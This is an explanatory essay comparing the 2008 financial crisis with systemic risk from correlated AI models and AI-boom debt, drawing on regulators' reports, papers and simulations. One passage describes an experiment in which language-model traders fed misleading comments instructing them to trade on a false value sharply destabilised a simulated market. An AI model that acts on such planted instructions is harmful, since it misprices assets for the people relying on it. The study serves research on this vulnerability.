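# The 2008 financial crisis as an analogy for AI systemic and concentration risk

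## The 2008 crisis and how it came to be compared with AI

The 2008 financial crisis began with losses on American home loans and became the worst financial and economic crisis since the Great Depression. In recent years, regulators, economists and writers on AI governance have compared the spread of artificial intelligence with finance just before the crisis. They see many institutions relying on a few suppliers and on similar models that few people understand, while supervisors examine firms one at a time and nobody monitors the system as a whole. They worry about systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads and stops the whole system from working.

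Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on which features of 2008 did the damage. Bad mortgages were only the start of it.

### How mortgage losses became a general crisis

The main official account is the January 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a ten-member panel that examined the crisis for the US Congress and interviewed more than 700 witnesses. The chain of events starts with subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit records. Lenders made many of these loans while house prices were rising and sold most of them to Wall Street firms, which pooled them and sold investors claims on the borrowers' monthly payments. The claims came in layers, with investors in the top layer paid first and those in the bottom layer taking the first losses.

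Banks then combined the lower-rated layers of many such pools into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities that pool loans or bonds and sell claims on them in layers, with the safest paid first. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explained that the rating agencies believed that if one of the pooled securities went bad, a second had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time. That assumption is reasonable when borrowers default for personal reasons such as illness or divorce, but wrong when house prices fall nationwide. Phil Angelides, who chaired the commission, told the European Parliament in *Remarks by Phil Angelides* (2011) that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, while only six American corporations held that rating at the beginning of 2010.

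The buyers paid largely with borrowed money. This is called leverage, and it means that a small fall in the value of the assets can wipe out the owner's capital. In 2007 the five big US investment banks had, by one of the inquiry's measures, as much as $40 of assets for each dollar of capital. At that ratio, a 2.5 per cent fall in the value of the assets uses up all the capital. Bear Stearns, one of the five, ended 2007 with $11.8 billion of equity against $383.6 billion of liabilities, figures that Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* took from the inquiry's report. It was borrowing between $50 billion and $70 billion overnight.

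Leverage also forces firms to sell assets when prices fall. A firm with $40 of assets and $1 of capital has a leverage ratio of 40 to 1. If the assets lose 1 per cent of their value, they are worth $39.60 and the firm's capital falls to 60 cents, which raises the ratio to 66 to 1. To get back to 40 to 1 without raising new capital, the firm has to sell nearly 40 per cent of its assets, leaving it with $24. If several firms hold the same securities and all do this in the same week, prices fall further and the next firm's capital shrinks too. Nobody has settled how much of the price collapse these sales caused. When the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked regulators and market participants about this in 2009, some said that asset sales had led to downward spirals in prices and others said that they had generally not seen it.

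Then the runs began. A run is a rush by lenders or depositors to withdraw their money before others do. Ordinary bank depositors had had little reason to run since the 1930s, because the government insured their deposits and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could lend to a bank that was short of cash. The investment banks belonged to the "shadow banking" system, a $13 trillion network that had outgrown the traditional banks by 2008 but had no such protection. Its members funded hard-to-sell mortgage assets with loans that lenders could decline to renew the next morning.

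In March 2008 Bear Stearns's lenders stopped renewing its overnight loans. JPMorgan Chase bought the firm with more than $29 billion of government assistance, according to a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). Bear's treasurer said that until that week he had never worried about overnight lending disappearing. The commission noted that the remaining investment banks shared Bear's weaknesses. In September Lehman Brothers failed; at the end of 2007 its real estate holdings had been more than four times its equity. The insurer AIG would have followed without a government rescue. Investors had thought all these firms were too big to fail, meaning that a collapse would do so much damage that governments would be expected to step in. The government rescued Bear and AIG but not Lehman, and the commission concluded that this inconsistency fed the panic. Lenders could not tell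 which firms were safe. A month before Lehman's collapse, even the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures the firm's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created.

By the time the inquiry reported, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and household wealth had fallen by an estimated total of nearly $11 trillion. Angelides had lowered that estimate to nearly $9 trillion by May 2011, in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Some of the loss came from the fall in house prices, which would have hurt even if no one had been leveraged. But the losses on mortgages and mortgage securities that first shook the markets were much smaller, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Firms that were leveraged 40 to 1 and had to renew their funding every day could not hold on to the securities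 the way investors who had bought them with their own money could have.

Supervisors missed much of this because they focused on the soundness of individual firms (microprudential supervision) rather than the stability of the system as a whole (macroprudential supervision). These aims can conflict, since selling assets to reduce leverage is prudent for one firm but ruinous when every firm does it. American capital and leverage rules applied to institutions individually, and examiners kept rating firms safe and sound until shortly before they collapsed. When Bear Stearns's mortgage hedge funds failed in June 2007, officials considered them "relatively unique", though many other funds held the same risks. Officials also believed that packaging and reselling mortgages had spread the risk, when it had concentrated it. The inquiry did not accept these mistakes as an excuse, finding that regulators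 had ample powers and chose not to use them.

Mathematical models play a smaller part in the official account of the crisis than the comparison with AI might suggest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed human action and inaction, not "computer models gone haywire", although it also found that banks and rating agencies had too often let models replace judgement. Four members dissented, in two separate statements. In one, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas complained that the majority's explanation was "too broad" because it did not separate the essential causes from the minor ones. Their complaint matters for the analogy because so much went wrong in 2008 that nearly any feature of modern AI will resemble some part of it. The analogy is stronger when the feature resembles something that turned losses into a crisis.

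### Gensler and Bailey's five pathways

The best-known version of the comparison comes from *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (Gensler and Bailey, 2020), published two years before ChatGPT was released. Gary Gensler was then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Lily Bailey was his research assistant. They argued that once most of finance had adopted deep learning, the branch of AI that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, the financial system might become more uniform and more interconnected, with wider gaps in its regulation. They described five pathways by which this could happen.

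Firms that train models on the same data will tend to get the same predictions and act on them together. Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance* gives the paper's example of traffic data, where Google owns the dominant sources. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) noted that in finance, the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange had come to dominate mortgage data by buying other companies. Gensler and Bailey saw a further problem in newer kinds of data, from phones, cars and wearable devices. These records do not go back far enough to cover a full financial cycle, so a model trained on them may have no example of a bust to learn from.

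Models can also end up similar because few specialists know how to build deep learning systems, and those who trained together tend to share habits, which the authors called the apprentice effect. As a precedent for this second pathway, model design, they cited the CDO market's reliance on just three rating agencies.

Both uneven and uniform regulation could do harm. Lightly regulated financial start-ups are likely to adopt deep learning faster than large banks or small community lenders, and some business may then move to where the rules are weakest. If regulators specify in detail what an acceptable model looks like, firms may all end up buying the same approved service from the same few providers.

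The fourth pathway is algorithmic coordination. Models at different firms might communicate with one another and settle on the same strategy, and supervisors might not detect it until afterwards. Here the authors could point to flash crashes, which are sudden plunges in market prices. One hypothesis partly attributes these to herding among high-frequency trading algorithms, in which many of them make the same decision at the same time.

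The last category is user interfaces, such as chatbots that give investment advice. If many customers consult the same few assistants and get the same answer, they may herd even where the firms do not, perhaps across an entire asset class.

All five describe ways that many firms might make the same mistake on the same day. None is about debt, and the damage would depend on the leverage and short-term funding that financial firms already carry. Gensler and Bailey were also writing about a future stage when deep learning is broadly adopted. They offered their main claim as a hypothesis but concluded more firmly that deep learning "is likely to increase systemic risks".

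Angelo Calvello, who has a stake in the matter because his company, Rosetta Analytics, invests with deep learning, disputed this in Institutional Investor's *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*. Calvello argued that two fund managers would have to make scores of identical choices about data, architecture and training before their models behaved alike. The real monoculture, a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models built from the same data or components, was according to Calvello in older quantitative investing. Most managers there use variants of the same decades-old techniques, and in the "quant quake" of 2007 that sameness produced the kind of herding Gensler feared. The example supports Gensler as much as Calvello, since it shows that shared models can move markets. Calvello's main point is a good objection to the 2020 argument when firms build their own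 models, but a much weaker one when they rent someone else's.

A notice from Universität Hamburg (2021) lists Gensler and Bailey's remedies, some for single firms and others for the system as a whole. Each firm should map its dependence on outside data and keep its own buffers. Supervisors should run stress tests, review many firms side by side and build buffers into the network. Gensler and Bailey judge that even all of these measures together would be "insufficient to the task".

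### Gensler's warnings at the SEC

In 2021 Gensler became chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. He returned to the subject in a July 2023 speech, *“Isaac Newton to AI” Remarks before the National Press Club*. By then many companies were building products on foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models. Gensler thought that one or a few of these models could come to dominate. They need vast amounts of data and computing power, which favours large companies, and the products built on them supply more data for improving them. Many financial firms might then act alike because each was "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator".

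In the speech, Gensler also discussed an existing supervisory tool, model risk management, the rules by which a bank documents, tests and challenges the models it relies on. He said that regulators would have to update their guidance on it, but that even then it "will not be sufficient" because it mainly addresses risks to individual firms. A bank can test a model thoroughly and still have no way of knowing that its competitors have approved the same one. Gensler made the link with 2008 explicit elsewhere. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *‘Deep learning’ foreshadows risks, says Gensler* reports that he cited the herding in subprime mortgages before the crisis, along with dot-com shares and the savings and loan failures of the 1980s.

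The rule that the SEC proposed on 26 July 2023 addressed a different problem, conflicts of interest. It would have required brokers and investment advisers that use predictive analytics, including AI, in dealing with investors to look for such conflicts, and it was meant to stop them from using the technology to steer investors to the firm's benefit and at the investor's expense. The rule was designed to protect customers, but firms could still herd even if they all complied.

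The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others (Vedder Price, *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, 2025). The agency does not intend to issue a final rule, according to the notice on its page *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). Any new attempt would require a new proposal and another round of public comment, as the lawyers Swan and Appelman pointed out in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (2025).

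### Three different comparisons

People who invoke 2008 in connection with AI may mean any of three things, and they often run them together.

Gensler discussed the use of AI by banks, funds and insurers to trade, lend and advise. These firms have leverage and are vulnerable to runs, so a crisis like that of 2008 could still happen, and AI may make one easier to trigger. For example, in simulations discussed by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, AI investors pulled their money out of a fund too readily.

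Other writers compare AI deployment as a whole to the financial system. Hospitals, employers and public agencies may all come to depend on a few models, and a fault in one model would reach them all. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) builds a framework for such cases from ideas in finance, complex systems theory and cybersecurity. An error, an outage or a security flaw can spread without anyone having borrowed money, so the lesson of 2008 applies only if something other than debt can turn a small failure into a large one.

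The remaining comparison concerns how the AI boom is financed. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and if AI earns less than they expect, their lenders will take losses. This is the only one of the three comparisons in which debt itself is the danger, so it would apply equally if the models were varied and fully understood, or if the companies were building railways.

### The borrowing behind the AI boom

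The fullest official treatment comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves the world's central banks. *Financing the AI boom*, which BIS published in January 2026, said that AI firms would have to move from paying for investment out of their own cash flow to borrowing for it, and that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate".

By June the tone was more pessimistic. According to BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), the five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres, were set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI from 2025 through 2026. This spending was outpacing their earnings and free cash flow, and some were issuing debt to cover the difference. The BIS attributed part of the spending to competition. If each company believes that only a few will end up with the market, each has a reason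 to spend more than it otherwise would. As spending rises, the sector's total surplus shrinks, and in the bank's model it could turn negative if AI disappoints.

Fortune (2026) highlighted the other half of the BIS's case, that how firms finance the spending matters as well as its size. The most prominent arrangement is circular financing, in which a chip maker or hyperscaler takes a stake in an AI laboratory and the laboratory commits to buying chips or computing power over several years. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion and the laboratory spends it all on that company's chips. The chip maker now has $10 billion of sales and a stake in a growing customer, but both depend on the laboratory finding paying users of its own. If it does not, the sales stop and the stake loses its value at the same time.

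Outside companies also build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, BIS economists called such obligations "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but mostly sit outside corporate balance sheets. The parties disclose little about the terms, and the BIS saw a risk that borrowers had pledged the same asset more than once. Private credit funds and insurers provide much of the money, and banks provide funding lines to the vehicles that hold the debt.

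The AI boom's hidden obligations and doubtful collateral resemble those of 2007, but the BIS gave this similarity little weight. It drew its closest parallels with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each case, a real technical advance attracted more capital than its returns could justify, and the boom ended in a recession. In this part of the report, the BIS cites the 2008 crisis only as a precedent for share prices and corporate credit falling sharply at the same time.

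The BIS's choice of parallels seems right, mainly because of the kind of debt involved. Bear Stearns had to find new lenders every day, whereas the hyperscaler borrowing that the BIS charts is long-term. A bondholder who loses confidence in a data centre can sell the bond at a loss but cannot demand immediate repayment. The resemblance to 2008 is closer for private credit funds, which over five years have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology, to about 15 per cent of their portfolios. Some funds for small investors have already faced rising withdrawal requests and have sold assets to meet them, although they had no contractual obligation to do so. Banks also lend to private credit funds, an exposure the BIS called "growing and opaque". That opacity would make it hard to predict how far losses on AI would spread.

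## Similar models that fail together

Before deep learning became common, large investors who followed similar rules tried to sell similar holdings at the same time, in October 1987 and again in August 2007, and each one's sales added to the others' losses.

### Two rushes to sell

Portfolio insurance was a strategy that some big institutions used in the 1980s to limit their losses. As the market fell, they sold shares, or futures contracts on a share index, according to a formula. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures of $60 billion to $90 billion for the shares managed this way by October 1987. The formula protected an investor as long as somebody else was willing to buy.

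The official inquiry, usually called the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), begins its account with bad news in mid-October. A large trade deficit pushed up interest rates, and a proposed tax law lowered the share prices of takeover targets. The market fell, which triggered sales under the portfolio insurers' formulas. A few mutual funds also sold to meet customer withdrawals. Other traders expected more of this selling and tried to sell first, which pushed prices down further and triggered the formulas again. The insurers did much of their selling in the futures market, and arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between futures and share prices, passed the pressure on to the stock market.

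On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares that Monday, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. One firm, Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, sold almost $1.1 billion of General Motors' portfolio in thirteen blocks of 2 million shares, according to Financial History (2018). Only 3 per cent of American shares changed hands in the four trading days to that Monday's close, but the total value of American shares fell by about $1 trillion. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each insurer had counted on the market to absorb its sales, which the market could have done if the other insurers had not been selling too.

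The CFTC (1988), which regulates the American futures markets where much of this happened, doubted the cascade theory because its assumptions might not match how people actually traded. It thought the theory described, at most, a brief realignment between futures and share prices that resulted from the general fall rather than causing it. The crash was also much less severe than the 2008 crisis. No clearing house or major investment bank defaulted, and the Federal Reserve supplied the markets with cash.

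Borrowed money played a larger part in August 2007. Quantitative hedge funds used statistical models to pick some shares to buy and others to bet against, so that their profits would depend little on the direction of the market. In the week of 6 August, several of these funds suffered unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that somebody had quickly liquidated at least one large portfolio, possibly to meet a margin call (a lender's demand for more collateral). The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, which gave those funds reason to sell too.

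In a later paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used hedge-fund returns, transaction data and a simulated strategy to work out when the selling happened. A short burst began at 10:45 a.m. on 1 August and lasted 45 minutes, and a longer one ran from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew capital, which made the losses worse. They described this account as conjecture.

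The funds' similarity had also encouraged them to borrow. As money poured into the strategy between 1995 and 2007, its returns shrank, and by 2007 funds needed 4.5 times as much leverage, according to *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?*, LeCompte's summary of the first paper. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, expects something similar if AI traders succeed. He argued in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) that capital would flow to the best model and that its users would then need more leverage to keep up their returns. He called the prediction that markets would become more correlated an "intuition" and said that it did not describe anything visible in markets at the time.

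### Why more firms may not mean more safety

Suppose that N investors each estimate the value of the same share, and that each one's error has variance s². If the correlation between any two errors is r, the variance of their average error is

s²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r)

The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², and dividing by N² gives the formula. With 100 investors and s equal to 1, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.10 if their errors are independent (r = 0), because most of the mistakes cancel out. If r is 0.3, it is about 0.55, and adding another 900 investors barely changes that figure. The average error of the 100 investors then varies about as much as that of three independent ones.

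Shared training data is one reason models with different designs can fail together. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked when several models trained on one dataset can avoid all failing on the same case. Retraining a model with a different random seed can help with errors caused by the randomness of training, but it does little for errors caused by a gap in the data, which require more data. For example, a random sample of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent requires a sample of about 460.

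Financial crises are hard to sample in this way because a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, according to *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023). Gensler and Bailey's concern that the data may cover no bust is therefore difficult to address by collecting more data. Even if firms built quite different models, all of them could still lack data from a bust.

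Firms may also choose the same model when they would do better with different ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that this can happen even if the shared model is the most accurate available. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) explains the result with two firms that hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. However accurate the firms' own algorithms are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though they would hire better candidates on average if both used their own.

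The reason is that a firm's use of a private algorithm benefits the other firm. If both firms use the same ranking, whichever goes first always takes the other's favourite candidate. A firm with its own ranking does so less often, but it alone bears the effects of that ranking's lower accuracy. A bank choosing a risk model could face the same incentive, and telling it to choose the most accurate model would not fix this. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the original result shows only a modest overall loss, and they cite later work in which letting firms choose their algorithms freely at worst halves the total benefit.

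### When each sale forces the next

In the hiring example everything happens once, but in a market the consequences of a shared error can feed into the next decision, as they did for the portfolio insurers. Correlation determines the size of the first wave of selling, and feedback determines how much more selling follows. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent fall triggers sales that lower them by another 0.5 per cent. The total fall is 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, or 4 per cent. If each 1 per cent fall instead triggers a further 0.8 per cent, the total is 10 per cent.

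To study what AI might change here, Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada, in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), model a market in which each trader must decide whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. Staying always costs c, and earns b if there is no crisis. Running earns nothing. The strength of the system is the fraction of traders who would have to run to bring it down, and each trader has only a rough private estimate of it. In equilibrium, there is a crisis whenever the strength is below c/b.

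AI changes this game in three ways. More precise estimates do not move the threshold, but they make behaviour all or nothing, so that almost nobody runs when the system is above it and almost everybody does when it is below. Common data gives traders a cue to act on together. The same system may then survive or collapse depending on what traders expect of one another. Speed moves the threshold itself. Human traders who try to run succeed only with probability p, while AI traders always get out. If AI traders make up a fraction m of the market, the threshold becomes

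(c/b)[(1 − m)p + m]

With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 when all traders are human and 0.40 when half are AI. A system that can survive the exit of 35 per cent of its traders is safe in the first market but fails in the second.

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably make ordinary days calmer and crises more severe, with runs that once took days or weeks finishing in minutes or hours. They think AI acts on the existing causes of crises (leverage, the scramble for safe assets under stress, and the difficulty of seeing who is exposed to what) and does not add a new one. They also expect a "risk monoculture", because firms will adopt whichever designs work best and buy data from the same vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global. But this is theory, and the formula for the threshold depends on speed, not similarity, so anything that helped human traders get out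 faster would raise p and have the same effect.

### How much language models' errors overlap

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in 2025 and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer roughly 60 per cent of the time (reported in Ross, So and colleagues, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026). Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

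Some of that agreement occurs only because certain wrong answers are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to remove this effect in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each, and estimated from the other models' answers how often any pair would agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs whose writing was most alike in its underlying patterns scored 0.167 on shared errors, and the least alike scored 0.086. A buyer could use this measure of similarity to choose models that fail together less often, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

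Ross and colleagues looked for the same thing in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remainder was correlated across models, more strongly among the more capable ones. Averaging any number of models could not bring the variance of this remainder below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so switching suppliers may not help a bank diversify. But the 21 pairs come from only seven models and overlap heavily, so the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the pattern.

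### AI traders in simulated markets

Correlated decisions are harmless, or even useful, when they are correct. Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. Next, the researchers gave every model eight comments in every round, all saying that the stated fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders.

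The comments included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tests whether the models follow bad instructions. It also had no human traders for comparison. But it shows that the same group of models can steady or destabilise a market depending on the text they are all given.

AI traders have herded less than people when researchers have compared the two. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment first run on financial professionals and then repeated with language models. The models followed their private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Information cascades, in which traders ignore what they know and copy those before them, appeared in 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'. When told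 to maximise profit, the models began to copy others when it was profitable, though they missed most of those opportunities. They also copied more often when it was not profitable.

These results are good evidence against the kind of herding that comes from watching other people. They are weaker evidence about monoculture, because the experiment gave each trader different private information. Ten banks that subscribe to the same data service and use similar models can ignore one another completely and still place the same order. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that in laboratory markets, language models' trades matched their stated expectations more closely than people's do, which is a reason to expect that the banks would act on a shared forecast.

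Kohli simulated clients of AI financial advisers, using returns on 20 large American stocks from 1990 to 2022 and AI chatbot market shares in which one provider had 80.5 per cent. By the correlation formula, the advice amounted to the opinions of about two independent investors, however many clients received it. That figure depends on Ross and colleagues' estimate of the correlation and on an assumption that clients' personal circumstances account for 40 per cent of the variation in advice.

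The market-wide selling came mainly from automatic risk controls, not from the agents' similar opinions, which mostly made them swap one share for another. Half of the agents cut a client's holdings when volatility passed a set level, and 30 per cent halved them once the client's portfolio had fallen more than 15 per cent from its peak. When the agents checked constantly and traded immediately, the worst falls they caused were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with an adviser that gave the same advice but reviewed each client once a month. Together, varying the trigger levels, spreading out the trades and limiting the agents' share of trading reduced these falls by 63 per cent. Spreading clients across more AI providers had almost no effect unless a single provider failed. A fault at a provider with 80 per cent of the clients did more than five times as much damage as a fault at one with 10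 per cent.

Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents holding 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, the final low was slightly higher than the real one, because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom. The simulation has no banks that can fail, so it leaves out most of what went wrong in 2008 and reproduces something closer to the 1987 crash.

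### Evidence from real portfolios

The International Monetary Fund (in its October 2024 report on financial stability), the Bank of England, the ECB and the Financial Stability Board have all warned that AI may make investors' behaviour converge. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, cite these warnings and look for such convergence in the holdings that investment managers report to the SEC each quarter. Their data covers 10,957 managers, but the comparison uses only those with at least $500 million. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity was 0.089 in the three years to late 2016 and 0.100 in the six years after. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 37.7 to 51.9 per cent.

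Portfolios did become more alike, but AI may not be the reason. Index funds grew over the same period, and a few technology companies came to make up much more of the market, which would put the same names at the top of many portfolios. Meng and Chen try to isolate the effect of AI statistically, but they infer from the convergence itself that 70 per cent of institutions had adopted AI, then use that estimate to calculate that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. Their figures for behaviour within the trading day come from their model; quarterly holdings cannot show whether managers sold in the same hour.

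### Two objections

Most of this evidence does not refute Calvello's argument in Institutional Investor that fund managers make too many separate design choices for their models to coincide. The experiments tested general-purpose language models, not the specialised ones that firms like Calvello's train for themselves. The argument is weakest on data. Calvello names the choice of datasets as the most obvious way in which managers differ, but also observes that many of them buy from the same few suppliers and that more than 1,000 institutions use BlackRock's investment platform, Aladdin. Shared data and platforms can give models with different designs the same blind spot.

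Hedden and Raghavan dispute the case against monoculture more broadly, and their paper carries extra weight because Raghavan helped to prove the 2021 result. They mainly dispute the claim that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. They also reject the complaint that monoculture leaves people less able to improve their chances, since the effect can go either way. They give more credit to the worry that monoculture wastes information. In their simulations, firms with independent algorithms hired better people than firms sharing an ordinary one, though a shared algorithm that averaged all the independent estimates did best of all. The objection they find most compelling is that a single system may stop trying options that did badly at first, so nobody finds out that they were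 good.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply about jobs works because the number of jobs is fixed. The number of loans is not, since banks can all lend less at once. If each bank rejects everybody below a certain score, a shared mistake can leave a borrower with no lender. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed cut-off has this effect in hiring, but say that it amounts to assuming fewer jobs. Banks do make fewer loans in a credit crunch. The number of shares that investors try to sell in a panic is not fixed either.

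### Where there is no price

Outside markets, correlated models are still more likely to fail together, but feedback is often missing. Ross and colleagues describe a possible exception, which they have not tested, in which hospitals use AI to claim as much as they can from insurers, while insurers use AI to refuse as many claims as they can. Each side would adapt to the other, and both billing and refusals could climb.

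A more typical case would be 200 hospitals using the same diagnostic model, which tends to miss a rare tumour. The harm could be 200 times as great as at one hospital, and a patient who sought a second opinion at another of these hospitals would get the same result. But a missed tumour at one hospital does not make the others more likely to miss one, whereas in 1987 each sale by a portfolio insurer brought the others closer to selling.

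## Trusted models, paid ratings and the checking of AI

Correlation was also the main risk in a CDO, because its safest layers would lose money only if many borrowers defaulted at once. Most investors relied on a rating that an agency had worked out with a model, rather than calculating that risk themselves.

### One number for a whole pool

The standard model for pricing and rating CDOs was the Gaussian copula, which David Li, a quantitative analyst, brought into credit markets with a paper published in 2000. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities, such as each borrower's chance of default, into the probability that the events happen together. In the simplest version, each loan gets a score,

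√r·M + √(1 − r)·Z

and defaults if the score is below a threshold. M and Z are random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. M is a shock common to all the loans, such as a fall in house prices. Z is different for each loan and stands for the borrower's personal troubles. The correlation between the scores of any two loans is r. If each loan has a 5 per cent chance of default, the threshold is −1.645, because a standard normal number is below −1.645 in 5 per cent of cases.

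In a large pool the individual shocks average out and only M matters. The share of loans that default is

Φ((−1.645 − √r·M)/√(1 − r))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. If r is 0.05, more than 20 per cent of the loans default only when M is below about −3.69, and the chance of that is about 1 in 9,000. If r is 0.3, M only has to be below about −1.72, and the chance is about 1 in 23. A layer that loses money only after a fifth of the loans have defaulted is extremely safe in the first case and fairly risky in the second.

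The safe rating therefore depended on one number, the correlation r, which modellers had to estimate from calm years because American house prices had not fallen nationwide since the 1930s. Calm years are misleading because, when there is no common shock (M = 0), the pool with the higher correlation looks safer, with 2.5 per cent of its loans defaulting against 4.6 per cent in the other pool. The default probability was also hard to estimate from calm years. With r still at 0.05, raising that probability from 5 to 10 per cent increases the chance of losing more than a fifth of the loans from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 50.

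CDOs were especially sensitive to the mistake. In a large mortgage pool, the luck of individual borrowers averages out, so whether a lower-rated layer pays depends mostly on M. Combining a hundred such layers from different pools adds little protection if they all depend on the same M. Anyone who entered a higher correlation into the formula could have seen this.

### Who paid for the rating

John Moody began selling guides to railroad bonds by subscription in 1909, and for decades investors paid for bond ratings. Around 1970 the agencies began to charge the issuers instead (Mayer, 2010, *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs*). One explanation is that photocopiers let investors read the reports without subscribing.

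The issuer now both chose and paid the agency. An investment bank could show a pool of mortgages to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. A reputation for generous ratings brought an agency more business, although agencies did not generally charge more for a triple-A. By 2006 their revenue from issuers was close to $5 billion a year.

Many buyers had no reason to complain about generous ratings, because banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities and so saved money too. Other buyers had no way to check the ratings. James Cayne, who had run Bear Stearns, recalled that nobody there was equipped to judge whether one bank's double-A security was better than another's.

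At the start of 2008, investors held almost 10,000 CDOs with ratings from Standard & Poor's (S&P). Almost half lost their original rating within the year. S&P had also rated almost 40,000 mortgage securities, and by the end of 2008 more than 70 per cent of them were in default or close to it. Mayer found that Moody's and Fitch, the other two large agencies, had almost identical records.

### How much the fee explains

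The House Financial Services Committee (2021), in a memo for a hearing on the credit rating agencies, listed inflated ratings as a primary cause of the crisis. In testimony for the same hearing, Rhee (2021) put the fees that issuers pay for ratings first among several problems that made one another worse.

The best evidence that issuers' fees alone don't explain inflated ratings comes from the two years after the market collapsed. Sales of new subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008, so S&P had hardly any new fees to gain by pleasing issuers. Lucas shows in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023) that S&P's ratings stayed too high anyway. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS expected 292 of the 400 subprime bonds behind a market index to lose principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 as investment grade, including 24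 as triple-A. More of the 400 bonds eventually defaulted than UBS had predicted.

Lucas was a UBS analyst at the time and later worked for Moody's, S&P's main rival, so he is not a neutral judge. But market prices supported his view, as insuring the riskiest investment-grade bonds in the index cost 85 to 94 per cent of their face value. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts had lost the skill to assess credit, after decades in which the company could make money without it. He accuses Fitch of doing more than any other agency to promote shopping for ratings, but found that its subprime ratings were the most accurate of the period, although still too high.

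This does not rule out the fee as a cause of inaccurate ratings. S&P had set the original ratings when there was plenty of business to win, and it may have been slow to correct them because every downgrade meant admitting a mistake. Lucas does show that removing the incentive to inflate a rating does not give an agency the ability to produce an accurate one.

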